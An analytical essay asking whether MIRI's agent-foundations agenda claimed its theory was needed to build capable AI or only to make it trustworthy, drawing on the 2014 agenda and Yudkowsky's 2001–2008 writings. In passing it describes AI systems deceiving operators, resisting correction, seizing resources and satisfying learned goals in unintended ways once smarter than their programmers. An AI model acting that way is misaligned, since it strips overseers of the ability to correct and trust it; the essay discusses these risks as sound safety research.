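# Were agent-foundations problems ever claimed as prerequisites for building capable AI?

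## The problems and the five claims made about them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2015 it had a research team of three and described its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact (MIRI, 2015). It published two research agendas between 2014 and 2016. The first was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), later revised as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The second, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), deals with systems that learn from data. The 2014 agenda is the one people still argue about. Its subject is agent foundations, the basic theory of how an agent (a program, a robot, or anything else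 that picks actions in pursuit of a goal) should learn, reason and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about.

Developers have since built very capable AI by training large neural networks, without anyone first solving the agenda's problems. Some people think this refutes MIRI, which they say claimed that AI needed a theory. Others reply that MIRI claimed people would need the theory to make such AI trustworthy, not to build it. The record is consistent with both readings. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the published arguments for this research and found that its proponents had sometimes used more than one, or had left it unclear which one they were making.

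### Four problems about agents inside the world

MIRI calls an AI system *aligned* if it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. The 2014 agenda splits the job of building one into three parts: an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, a way of giving it good goals, and a design that lets programmers correct their mistakes. The first part, *highly reliable agent design* (HRAD), contains four problems.

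All four problems arise because standard theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees pixels but is not part of the game. A real machine is made of the same stuff as its environment, is far smaller than it, and has to reason about itself as one more physical object.

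*Realistic world-models* is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described the best-known idealized learner in 1964. It considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and discards the programs that predict wrongly. This works in theory for an observer outside the world, but a machine inside the world is too small to store even one complete and correct hypothesis about it. Specifying goals is also hard. Suppose someone wants a machine to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine comes to model matter as quantum fields, it needs a way to find the carbon atoms in that model, and nobody knows a general way to do this.

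*Decision theory* is the study of which available action is best. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and take the one with the best result, but this requires reasoning about impossibilities when the agent is a deterministic program, because the program will take only one action. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so favors defection. However, the copy will make the same move as the program, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection, and joint cooperation is better for both.

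In a second example, from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One such sentence is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent proved this sentence, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five instead of the ten.

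*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one input chute, two output chutes and a complicated Rube Goldberg machine inside. Someone who knows the machine's exact design may still not know which chute a ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner who knows the design also knows all its consequences. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives a simpler example, in which a sensible reasoner assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. The definition of pi determines that digit, so a reasoner who respected every logical implication would have to assign a probability of 0 or 1.

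*Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. A machine that designs a smarter successor cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on more abstract grounds. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose makers could not predict its moves but knew from its search method that it was selecting them to win. Even this kind of trust is hard to justify for an agent that relies on formal proof. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot certify a successor that reasons with the same logic.

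MIRI aimed to solve these problems *in principle*, meaning that it could write a program that would solve them given unlimited computing power. In the dispute, "the theory" means a set of such solutions. Researchers have made progress on parts of it and still work on these topics. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, for example, includes decision theory and embedded agency among its research areas.

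### Five claims about what the theory is for

Most of the argument is over two claims. The *capability-prerequisite claim* is that nobody can build highly capable AI without first solving these problems. The *alignment-prerequisite claim* is that nobody is likely to build highly capable AI *that deserves trust* without first making progress on them. Leave out the hedges for a moment, and write C for "the system is highly capable", A for "the system deserves trust" and T for "someone had solved the theory first". Then the claims, made about every system anyone builds, are:

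- capability-prerequisite: C → T
- alignment-prerequisite: (C and A) → T

The capability-prerequisite claim implies the alignment-prerequisite claim, because if every capable system requires the theory, then every capable and trustworthy system does too. The converse does not hold. A capable but untrustworthy system built without the theory would contradict the capability claim (C → T) but would be consistent with the alignment claim ((C and A) → T).

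That case is also the one that worried Soares and Fallenstein, who warned that people might build powerful AI long before they had the tools to use it safely. Under the alignment-prerequisite claim, the missing theory is a reason for urgency. Had they believed the capability-prerequisite claim, they would have had much less to warn about, because nobody could build the dangerous system without developing the theory along the way.

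Three more claims sit close enough to these two that people slide between them.

The *usefulness claim* is that solving the problems would also make capable AI easier to build, though it could be built without solving them. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that this might be true. Some people consider this a reason not to do the research. According to Rice and Manheim, Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories that MIRI built on, argued that such work could do harm by speeding up AI, and gave this as a reason he had stopped doing it. Someone can share that worry without thinking the theory is necessary.

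The *embodiment claim* is that any highly capable AI will contain good reasoning of the kind the theory describes, whether or not its designers understand it. Similarly, human brains cope tolerably with logical uncertainty, though evolution produced them without a theory of it. The embodiment claim becomes the capability-prerequisite claim if one adds the premise that designers can only put into a machine what they understand. That premise seems like common sense for a program that engineers write line by line, but it is false for a neural network, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and no engineer has to understand the reasoning that results.

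Finally, the *understanding-first forecast* is the prediction that the people who build general AI will understand the algorithms by which it thinks. Someone can expect this without thinking that such understanding is necessary for building general AI. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, did not expect developers to have this understanding in 2016. A reviewer of MIRI's papers had written that developers were unlikely to have a strongly principled understanding of the reasoning in practical AI systems. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that he saw no disagreement about that, and guessed that they really disagreed about how hard alignment would be without such understanding.

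### If someone builds it without the theory

If a company trained a system that did most intellectual work at an expert's level while nobody had the theory, that would count against some of the five claims much more than against others.

| Claim | What it predicts here | How it fares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability-prerequisite | No such system can exist | Refuted |
| Alignment-prerequisite | The system probably does not deserve trust | Untouched by the system's existence |
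| Usefulness | The theory would have made the work easier | Untouched |
| Embodiment | The system contains good reasoning of the theory's kind | Open until someone looks inside |
| Understanding-first forecast | The builders understand how the system thinks | Wrong |

The alignment-prerequisite claim is untouched, but that doesn't mean it is supported. Testing it requires finding out whether a system deserves trust, which is much harder than finding out whether it is capable. A system shows it is capable by doing the task, but good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because the agenda is concerned with situations the testers did not think of. Critics can reasonably complain that this makes the claim hard to refute, and ask its defenders what evidence they would accept. A long record of very capable systems behaving well where the stakes are high, together with another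 explanation of why they do, ought to count heavily against the claim. Bad behavior fits the claim but doesn't strongly confirm it, since carelessness or commercial haste could produce the same behavior even if the theory were useless.

The embodiment claim needs a different sort of evidence. A system that assigns a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being 7 behaves as a theory of logical uncertainty would recommend, but it might do so through a compact general method or through many special-purpose tricks. Rice and Manheim report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with MIRI's approach, based his views partly on the intuition that the details of good reasoning may be "messy". If they are, capable systems could reason well without containing anything that resembles the theory.

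The imagined success does limit how useful the theory could have been, because the builders succeeded without it. The theory might still have saved them years, but we can't tell from the existence of the finished system.

### Strengths and slippery words

Each claim also comes in several strengths, and the same evidence bears on them differently. One counterexample refutes "The theory is necessary for trustworthy AI" but only somewhat weakens "Trustworthy AI is unlikely without the theory." No number of counterexamples refutes "Trustworthy AI is easier with the theory," because it is a comparison. Rice and Manheim state three of the four arguments they collect in the strongest form, that alignment is hopeless without the research. Soares was slightly more cautious, calling a solid understanding of a system's abstract reasoning "fairly indispensable" for adequate safety guarantees. The claims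 can also differ in how much theory they require, and a complete solution to all four problems would take researchers far more work than some progress on them.

C → T implies (C and A) → T, but the implication can fail when the claims are hedged from "always" to "usually". In a contrived example, ninety-five of a hundred capable systems came after someone had solved the theory, five came before, and only those five deserve trust. Capable AI then usually needs the theory, although trustworthy capable AI never does. Someone who defends a hedged capability-prerequisite claim therefore needs a separate argument for the hedged alignment-prerequisite claim.

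Soares and Fallenstein wanted research to concentrate where better understanding is "necessary to construct a minimal reliable generally intelligent system". Without the word "reliable", the phrase would express the capability-prerequisite claim. They used the word more narrowly than everyday engineering does. In the original version of the agenda, they explained an architecture that reliably pursues its goals as one that is "alignable in the first place". In the everyday sense, a reliable machine is one that keeps working. The phrase would then still be partly about capability, because an AI that fails at half its tasks is both unreliable and not very capable.

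"Good reasoning" has the same defect, since it can mean reasoning that gets results or reasoning that its designers can follow and endorse. "Foundations" is ambiguous too. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the 2014 agenda as focusing on "the mathematical foundations for AGI", AGI being artificial general intelligence. A reader who thinks of the foundations a house needs to stand will take this as the capability-prerequisite claim. But in mathematics, foundations can come long after a subject is in use. Gamblers and insurers had been calculating odds for centuries when Andrey Kolmogorov put foundations under probability theory in 1933.

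## What Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute said before 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins and was its main writer on AI design. Of his remarks, one in *The Martial Art of Rationality*, a blog post from 22 November 2006, sounds most like a claim that agent-foundations problems must be solved to build capable AI. He wrote that he had learned what he knew about rationality while working on artificial general intelligence. He added in parentheses that succeeding at that work would require "sufficient mastery of rationality" to assemble a whole, functioning rationalist from toothpicks and rubber bands.

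Rice and Manheim quote the remark and point out that it is about AI research in general, not AI safety in particular. Taken alone, it means that nobody can build general AI without mastering the theory of rationality.

The post is about teaching people to think better, and the remark helps set up a contrast. Someone who wants to reason better has to work with a brain that evolution built and that they can't rewire, while an AI designer must supply every part. If people will make AI that way, the designer obviously needs to understand reasoning. The remark therefore combines the embodiment claim (a working AI contains good reasoning) with the premise that designers can only put into a machine what they understand. Yudkowsky didn't argue for this premise in the post, and he had rejected it less than three months earlier.

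### Understanding and computing power

The rejection is in Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), the draft of which is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006). He suggested asking how much understanding researchers need to build AI, instead of the more common question of how much hardware AI requires. He described the understanding needed as a minimum "that decreases as a function of hardware improvements". His limiting case was natural selection, which produced human intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding.

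Yudkowsky had already made the argument at more length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He used "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, which is roughly what MIRI later called aligned AI. He argued that researchers need less understanding to build AI as hardware becomes more powerful. But he thought the understanding they need to make it Friendly stays about the same, because Friendliness depends on design and depth of understanding, not on raw computation.

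Yudkowsky thought that, on the computers of 2001, the understanding needed to build an AI, u(h), was greater than the understanding needed to make it Friendly, f. Anyone who could build an AI on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop chip of the time, would be vastly smarter than he was and would, he hoped, know far more about Friendliness too. But as computers improved, u(h) would eventually drop well below f, and people could then build AI while knowing much too little to make it Friendly. With vast computing power, any good hacker might be able to build one. With a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, someone might even create AI by accident. He also expected that, given enough computing power, directed evolution (breeding programs by repeated selection) would work at least as well as deliberate design, although Friendliness would be harder to achieve that way. Waiting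 would therefore make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, so he concluded that Friendly AI should come soon after computers were fast enough for AI.

On this account, the claim that capable AI requires deep understanding may be true of the first decades of computing and false later. Yudkowsky also thought the change was dangerous. In the 2006 chapter he called it acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but wrote: "What is not acceptable is succeeding at AI and failing at Friendly AI." His reason was that Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, was lowering the barrier that kept people from building AI "without a deep understanding of cognition". That reason rules out the capability-prerequisite claim. The quoted warning alone is compatible with it, because someone could think that AI needs a theory of reasoning and that Friendliness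 needs a further theory of goals.

Two other passages in the chapter suggest the opposite. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers building an AI to discover the orbits of the planets would need to know the mathematics of Bayesian probability, which describes how to revise beliefs in light of evidence, but not Newtonian mechanics. He also wrote that only missing knowledge kept humanity from building dangerous AI, which would not require large installations as nuclear weapons do. Both passages make most sense if programmers write the AI's reasoning deliberately, as Yudkowsky intended to do. Neither negates what he wrote about hardware in the same chapter.

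### The posts of 2007 and 2008

The best evidence that Yudkowsky did claim agent-foundations problems as prerequisites for building capable AI is his November 2007 parable, *Artificial Addition*. He imagined people who evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators are giant lookup tables that experts fill in by hand, and they return an error for 200 plus 200. Some people want to improve them by entering more facts, evolving an adder or scanning the neurons of a human brain, and one predicts that computers will be powerful enough in 2031. Another wants to train neural networks to add "without we, our creators, ever understanding how they do arithmetic".

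Yudkowsky complained that nobody in the parable tries to find out what addition is. He called the problem "unsolvable without its key" and wrote of attempts to work around it, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

Yudkowsky also gave a real example of the kind of insight he thought general AI still needed: the computer scientist Judea Pearl's graphical models, which represent how events depend on one another in terms of probability. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar. If the owner then learns of a small earthquake nearby, a burglary becomes less likely, because the earthquake would explain the alarm. Researchers had devised dozens of special logics to capture this sort of inference and kept having to patch them, whereas Pearl's models handle it without patches.

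Read literally, the post rules out building AI without understanding it. It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the missing key is some insight into intelligence, and the post does not identify this insight with the four problems that MIRI later put in its agenda. Evolution, which does not understand arithmetic, also gave the people in the parable their ability to add, and this is a counterexample to the parable's moral. At most, Yudkowsky could conclude that blind methods are hopeless for people with limited time and computing power.

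Some readers noticed that the argument could be about safety rather than capability. Yudkowsky had compared building AI without insight to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. One commenter replied that random shots are at least more likely to hit than no shots. Another compared general AI to the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be very unfortunate, and wrote that nobody could *responsibly* shoot without enough understanding. That is a good argument for the alignment-prerequisite claim, and it holds even if some blindfolded shots hit.

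Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 7 December 2008 in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, this time stating the exceptions. He listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence and objected to the habits of thought behind all of them, but granted that a belief in such methods is "not necessarily false". He wrote that two of the five, copying the human brain in detail and evolving intelligence by simulated natural selection, would eventually work with enough time and resources, though evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets.

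He made no such concession for the first proposal on the list, which was to buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. Of the proposals, this one most resembles what AI companies later did. One can argue that training a network is also a blind search, so his concession about evolution covers it, but Yudkowsky didn't draw that connection in the post. He was friendlier to machine learning in the comments, where he called statistical learning "cool" and liked that its researchers could often state what kind of regularity an algorithm exploits. He reserved his scorn for start-ups that set out to build general AI and still believed that "mysterious algorithms can work".

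The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, objected that some systems may be just a mass of details, and that anyone counting on insights should ask how often they arrive and how many AI would need. Yudkowsky answered that people should ask whether compact insights into intelligence exist before asking how soon anyone is likely to find them. The reply is fair, but the existence of an insight doesn't show that builders need it.

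At least one retelling soon left out the concession. MinibearRex's rerun of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, opened with a summary from the site's wiki, according to which anyone who wants to make "actual progress" has to truly understand what they are trying to make. A reader quoted this line and objected that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand, but work". The objection is correct and refutes the summary, but it does less damage to the post, because Yudkowsky had already allowed that people could build an intelligence they did not understand. The post remained easy to find, and MIRI reprinted it in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a year before the first research agenda.

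### Why he expected such an AI to be untrustworthy

Yudkowsky wanted a theory mainly because an AI built without one could work well and still have the wrong goals. He illustrated this in the 2006 chapter with a story that he warned might be apocryphal. US Army researchers collect 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train a neural network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half perfectly. But when the Pentagon tests the network on different photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

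The researchers in the story tested the network on pictures it had not seen, but those pictures had the same flaw as the training pictures, so the test did not catch the problem. Yudkowsky applied this to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to value it. A weak machine can produce smiles only by making people happy, but a powerful one might satisfy the same learned standard by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The AI would appear to work throughout its development and fail once it was smarter than its programmers, who could then no longer correct it. Hibbard replied that the tank analogy does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general. Yudkowsky's point about testing doesn't depend on the details of Hibbard's proposal, however.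 He repeated it in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his beliefs from December 2008, where he wrote that testing is not enough to guarantee that programmers have transmitted their values.

This also explains why his objections to neural networks in the chapter are mostly about trust. He granted that neural networks and evolutionary programming had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades". But he objected that users couldn't see how a network was making its decisions, and that evolved code might do what they asked in the tested circumstances while also doing something else. His "nightmare scenario" was that mature, powerful and public techniques would combine to produce AI but couldn't produce Friendly AI, so safety researchers would have to redo three decades of work from scratch. The chapter thus made the full alignment-prerequisite claim eight years before the agenda.

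### A plan to build the machine

At first the institute intended to build the AI itself. MIRI's 2024 account of its history describes the original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and dates the shift to alignment to around 2003. The change must have begun earlier, because Yudkowsky was already treating unfriendly AI as a threat to human survival in 2001. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he later compared his first plan to proposing to build a gun, load it and put it to his own head.

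The official statements of purpose changed more slowly:

| Year | The institute's stated aim |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
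| 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

Other documents show the same shift. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues said the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in which machines make themselves smarter and so become better at making further improvements. But in a video the institute hosted in 2011, Yudkowsky still said that someone had to build a Friendly AI, and that the institute was that someone.

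The 2013 wording was a compromise between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director. MIRI's new bylaws listed research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser wrote in June 2013 that he hoped this last step would not be necessary, but that he had to stay open to it. MIRI had also decided that spring to do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. By the time it wrote its agenda, MIRI had stopped defining itself as a builder of AI, but it had not ruled out becoming one.

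A group that plans to build an AI has a good reason to treat the theory of intelligence and the theory of safety as one project, because a method for building capable AI is no use to the group unless it can trust the result. Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could invent Friendliness at the last moment and add it to a finished design. The builders would have to understand from the start how their AI reasons, and they would use that understanding to make it both work and be safe. In 2001 he estimated that most of the labor would go into capability, with Friendliness taking at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI.

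For such a group, the capability-prerequisite claim (C → T) and the alignment-prerequisite claim ((C and A) → T) are hard to tell apart. If the only systems under discussion are ones the institute would be willing to finish, every capable system is also meant to be trustworthy, so the two claims are equivalent. They differ for systems that other people might build. The toothpick remark may simply be a would-be builder's description of his own job, but the post doesn't make this clear.

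By the end of this period, the institute clearly distinguished building general AI from building Friendly AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilization was not handling the problem, so the mission was to go and do it. He had little hope of showing results to some unconnected AI project thirty years later, though he allowed that the work need not happen at MIRI itself. The same conversation includes an argument that some strategic lessons come only from trying to build the systems, such as how much *extra* work Friendly AI takes beyond the work needed for general AI. It would make little sense to measure this if general AI already required everything that Friendly AI does.

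The institute's main technical paper of that year, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, is about self-modifying agents. It deals with one case of Vingean reflection, the question of how an agent that relies on formal proof could approve building successors much like itself, including in their goals. The goals matter most because Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI involved many rounds of self-improvement, each of which had to leave the AI's goals intact. A careless project could let the goals drift and might still build a very powerful system.

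### How firmly he held each claim

Yudkowsky did not hold that building capable AI always requires solving agent-foundations problems first. He denied this in 2001, 2006 and 2008, before and after the two posts that suggest it, so it was not an early belief that he later gave up. Critics can fairly quote *Artificial Addition* against him if they also quote what he conceded a year later.

There is a better case for attributing a weaker claim to Yudkowsky, that nobody would build general AI on the computers of the next few decades without a major insight into intelligence. He never put it in those words, but it fits what he wrote about a Moon-sized computer and the fact that he didn't discuss scaling up neural networks. In the 2006 chapter he also doubted that a thousand times more hardware would produce anything like a thousand times more effective intelligence, though he admitted that such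 doubt was unreliable without a calculation. Later progress can count against this claim without counting against the claim about prerequisites for alignment, which he held firmly throughout.

Yudkowsky was just as firm about the usefulness claim. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorized facts about acids without knowing about atoms. Once scientists understood atoms, he wrote, "things got much easier to do". He was claiming that insight saves effort, which is compatible with his view that brute force would also eventually produce AI.

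His support for the embodiment claim is less clear. The toothpick remark assumes that a finished AI would be a "complete working rationalist", but the same post is largely about the systematic errors of human brains, which are still intelligent. A process like evolution might therefore produce a highly capable system that reasons only partly as a theory would recommend.

Yudkowsky hoped, more than he predicted, that researchers would understand AI before they built it. In his 2006 chapter, he described one path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms until they have an AI, with "no deep understanding of how the combined system works", but he did not say how likely this was. The institute's plan required only that one group that understood its AI finish before computers became fast enough for everyone else to build one without understanding it.

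## The 2014 overview paper and its revised version

Yudkowsky had written about AI as someone who planned to build it. In December 2014, MIRI released an overview paper, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein instead meant this paper, along with six more detailed ones, as a guide for other researchers who wanted to start work on alignment early. They therefore had to explain why people worried about dangerous AI should spend their time on decision theory and logical uncertainty.

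The paper has two main versions, and their wording differs at several of the points people argue about. MIRI rewrote parts of it in 2015 and renamed it in 2016, but its website lists the renamed paper under 2014, so the later version is easy to mistake for the earlier one.

### The argument for putting theory first

In the 2014 text, Soares and Fallenstein begin by arguing that people shape the world because they are intelligent, so machines much more intelligent than people could change it enormously. Almost every goal is easier to achieve with more resources. By default, then, such a machine would have reasons to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators, and resist correction, even without malice or a lust for power.

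They then argue that testing can't show that a machine is safe. Their example is a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a program that develops designs through repeated variation and selection) to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation of only the features that seemed relevant. A machine smarter than its programmers could find far stranger solutions, so even after extensive tests the programmers would rely on a "gut-level intuition" that it would behave as well in the world as in the laboratory.

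The example also bears on capability, although Soares and Fallenstein didn't use it that way. Bird and Layzell's algorithm produced an oscillating signal by a method no engineer had planned, so blind search can evidently find things that work before anyone understands them.

They argued that to be confident in a system, people also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well. This means knowing both precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Researchers can't work on the second until someone has a practical design for a smarter-than-human system, but they can start on the first now. For instance, nobody has a satisfactory measure of how well an agent does when it is part of the world it acts on.

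So even complete success with the agenda would not have shown that any actual machine was safe, or produced a design for one. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that aligning real systems would take much more work, most of which could hardly begin without working designs.

Finally, they asked whether AI researchers would develop the theory in the normal course of their work. They thought this was possible. Theory and application have each often come first. But they claimed that in safety-critical applications, where mistakes can kill people, "it is crucial that the theory come first".

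The restriction to safety-critical applications would make little sense if nobody could build highly capable AI without the theory, because the theory would then have to come first whether or not lives depended on it. Nor would anyone need to insist on developing the theory first.

The argument shows that people need some formal understanding more convincingly than it shows that they need this particular theory. Someone could accept every step and still doubt that the understanding has to include, say, an account of how an agent should reason about its own copies. Soares and Fallenstein gave separate reasons for each topic, and their general thesis was more modest than the word "crucial" suggests. In the introduction they said only that research possible today "will make it easier to develop aligned systems in the future". That would still be true if people could build aligned systems without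 that research, but with more difficulty.

### How they chose the problems

Many research topics could help with safety, so Soares and Fallenstein chose ones they considered tractable, uncrowded, focused and impossible to delegate safely to machines.

A topic is tractable if it contains concrete open problems that researchers can make progress on immediately. Nobody had a design for a smarter-than-human machine to experiment on, so the tractable work was mostly theoretical. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a summary on the Future of Life Institute's website, defends such early work with an example from computer security. The computer scientist Butler Lampson used toy models to study covert channels two decades before anyone observed them in the wild. Covert channels are routes by which a program can leak information through something not meant for communication. (The summary's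 byline is Soares's, but its introduction presents Muehlhauser as the writer.)

An uncrowded topic is one that few people are working on and that ordinary AI research may not solve. Program verification uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. Soares and Fallenstein called it "absolutely crucial" for very reliable programs, but they left it out because it already had an active research community.

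They used "focused" to describe topics that yield tools for designing aligned systems in particular, as opposed to intelligent systems in general. They explained that a great deal of research was already going into making AI more capable and comparatively little into aligning it. They also thought people might learn enough about intelligence in practice to set off an intelligence explosion before understanding reasoning well enough to build a reliably aligned system. In that situation, teams would be tempted to cut corners.

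It's hard to see how a prerequisite for all capable AI could meet these two conditions. Every AI company would need it, so ordinary research would eventually have to reach it, and it would help careless companies as much as careful ones. Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics partly because they expected that others could manage without them.

The condition about delegation rests on the idea that a smart enough machine could improve itself, which goes back to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project on AI. If that is right, machines may do much of the research that leads to superintelligence, and people need to solve in advance only the problems they can't safely hand over to them.

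People can hand computer vision and language processing over to machines. Seeing and communicating well helps a machine achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to improve those abilities. In the revised version, Soares and Fallenstein added that a capable enough automated engineer could make solid contributions to these fields even if its own vision or command of language was poor at first. A machine with the wrong goals has no such reason to fix them, because nothing is wrong by the standard of those goals. And if a machine has reasons to deceive people, they can't rely on it to design one that doesn't.

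The omission of vision and language is good evidence that this was not a list of what researchers had to solve to make AI work, since such a list would surely have included both. The idea of an automated engineer that could barely read was mistaken, because the general-purpose systems that companies later built learned language before they became good engineers. But the reason for the omission still holds, since plenty of other people were already working on language.

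The rule fits some topics on the agenda better than others. A machine that is bad at handling logical uncertainty will plan poorly whatever its goals are, so improving at this would serve its goals, just as improving its eyesight would. One could therefore object that the machine can be left to make this improvement itself. Soares and Fallenstein raised a version of this objection in the 2014 text, where they considered that someone might build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to areas where people trust it, and let it work out a better decision theory.

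They answered that people didn't yet know enough even for this indirect approach, and that delegating a crucial task before understanding what it is would be risky. Someone who understands Bayesian probability can ask a machine for better and better approximations to it, while someone who doesn't can only ask for "good ways to update probabilities" and will have trouble judging the answer. This is a reasonable worry about whether people could trust the machine's work, but it gives no reason to think that the machine couldn't do the work.

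### What they said about building AI without the theory

Soares and Fallenstein answer the question most directly near the end of the 2014 text, where they explain that researchers might not develop the theory by default. Systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" (methods that work well enough in practice without any guarantee) "might be capable of creating or attaining superintelligence", they wrote, but "it is unlikely that such systems could be aligned with human interests."

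The first half of the sentence denies that solving these problems is a prerequisite for capable AI, and the second half claims, hedged with "unlikely", that it is a prerequisite for alignment. The paper makes similar concessions about individual problems, for example that existing methods of causal reasoning, though flawed, might be good enough for a smarter-than-human system.

We can't tell from the sentence how likely they thought this was. They could have written "might be capable" while expecting that poorly understood heuristics would very probably fail and that whoever succeeded would do so through insight. The sentence does show that they didn't think insight was necessary.

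Soares and Fallenstein ended the paper with a worry that only makes sense if people can build unsafe AI. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein feared the opposite, that society would fail to reject unsafe systems, or that someone would wrongly believe a smarter-than-human system was aligned. They called for a large research effort on alignment whether or not it followed the path they had laid out, though critics sometimes remember them as insisting on a single theory.

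### Sentences that suggest the theory is needed for capability

Still, readers had some basis for the other impression. More than half of the paper's pages are about how agents should reason, and Soares and Fallenstein sometimes described this work as if it were a contribution to AI as a whole.

They compared the task to Claude Shannon's 1950 analysis of computer chess, and said that people need concepts like his before they can design practical chess programs. Immediately afterward, in the opening of the second section, they wrote that "we must put theoretical foundations under the field of general intelligence". If general intelligence is like chess in this respect, nobody can build it without the theory. Quoted alone, that sentence makes a fair case for the capability reading. However, in the next paragraph they ask whether the foundations might come after the application, and limit their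 claim to cases where lives are at risk.

A little further on, they use the phrase "necessary to construct a minimal reliable generally intelligent system", in which "reliable" is ambiguous. The context suggests that they meant trustworthy. They had just said that people needn't solve everything in advance, since early smarter-than-human systems could take over the work of designing safer ones, if people could "sufficiently" trust their research. The minimal system is therefore the first machine that people could safely put to work on the rest of the problem, and being clever would not be enough to qualify.

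Soares and Fallenstein also conceded something close to the usefulness claim. In response to the complaint that the agenda sounded more like general AI theory than alignment research, they wrote that progress on it "could indeed make it easier to design intelligent systems in general". A theory of logical uncertainty, for example, might improve people's understanding of intelligence in any machine. But they thought this progress would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, because it is much easier to design a trustworthy heuristic once one knows exactly what the heuristic is supposed to approximate.

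That reply is in slight tension with the requirement that topics be focused, which meant that a topic should help with aligned systems in particular. They were now conceding that their topics would help with both aligned systems and powerful systems in general, while claiming that the benefits would be very unequal. They didn't try to measure the inequality. A company that wants only a powerful system also benefits from knowing what its heuristics approximate, but it can use trial and error instead and accept results it can't explain.

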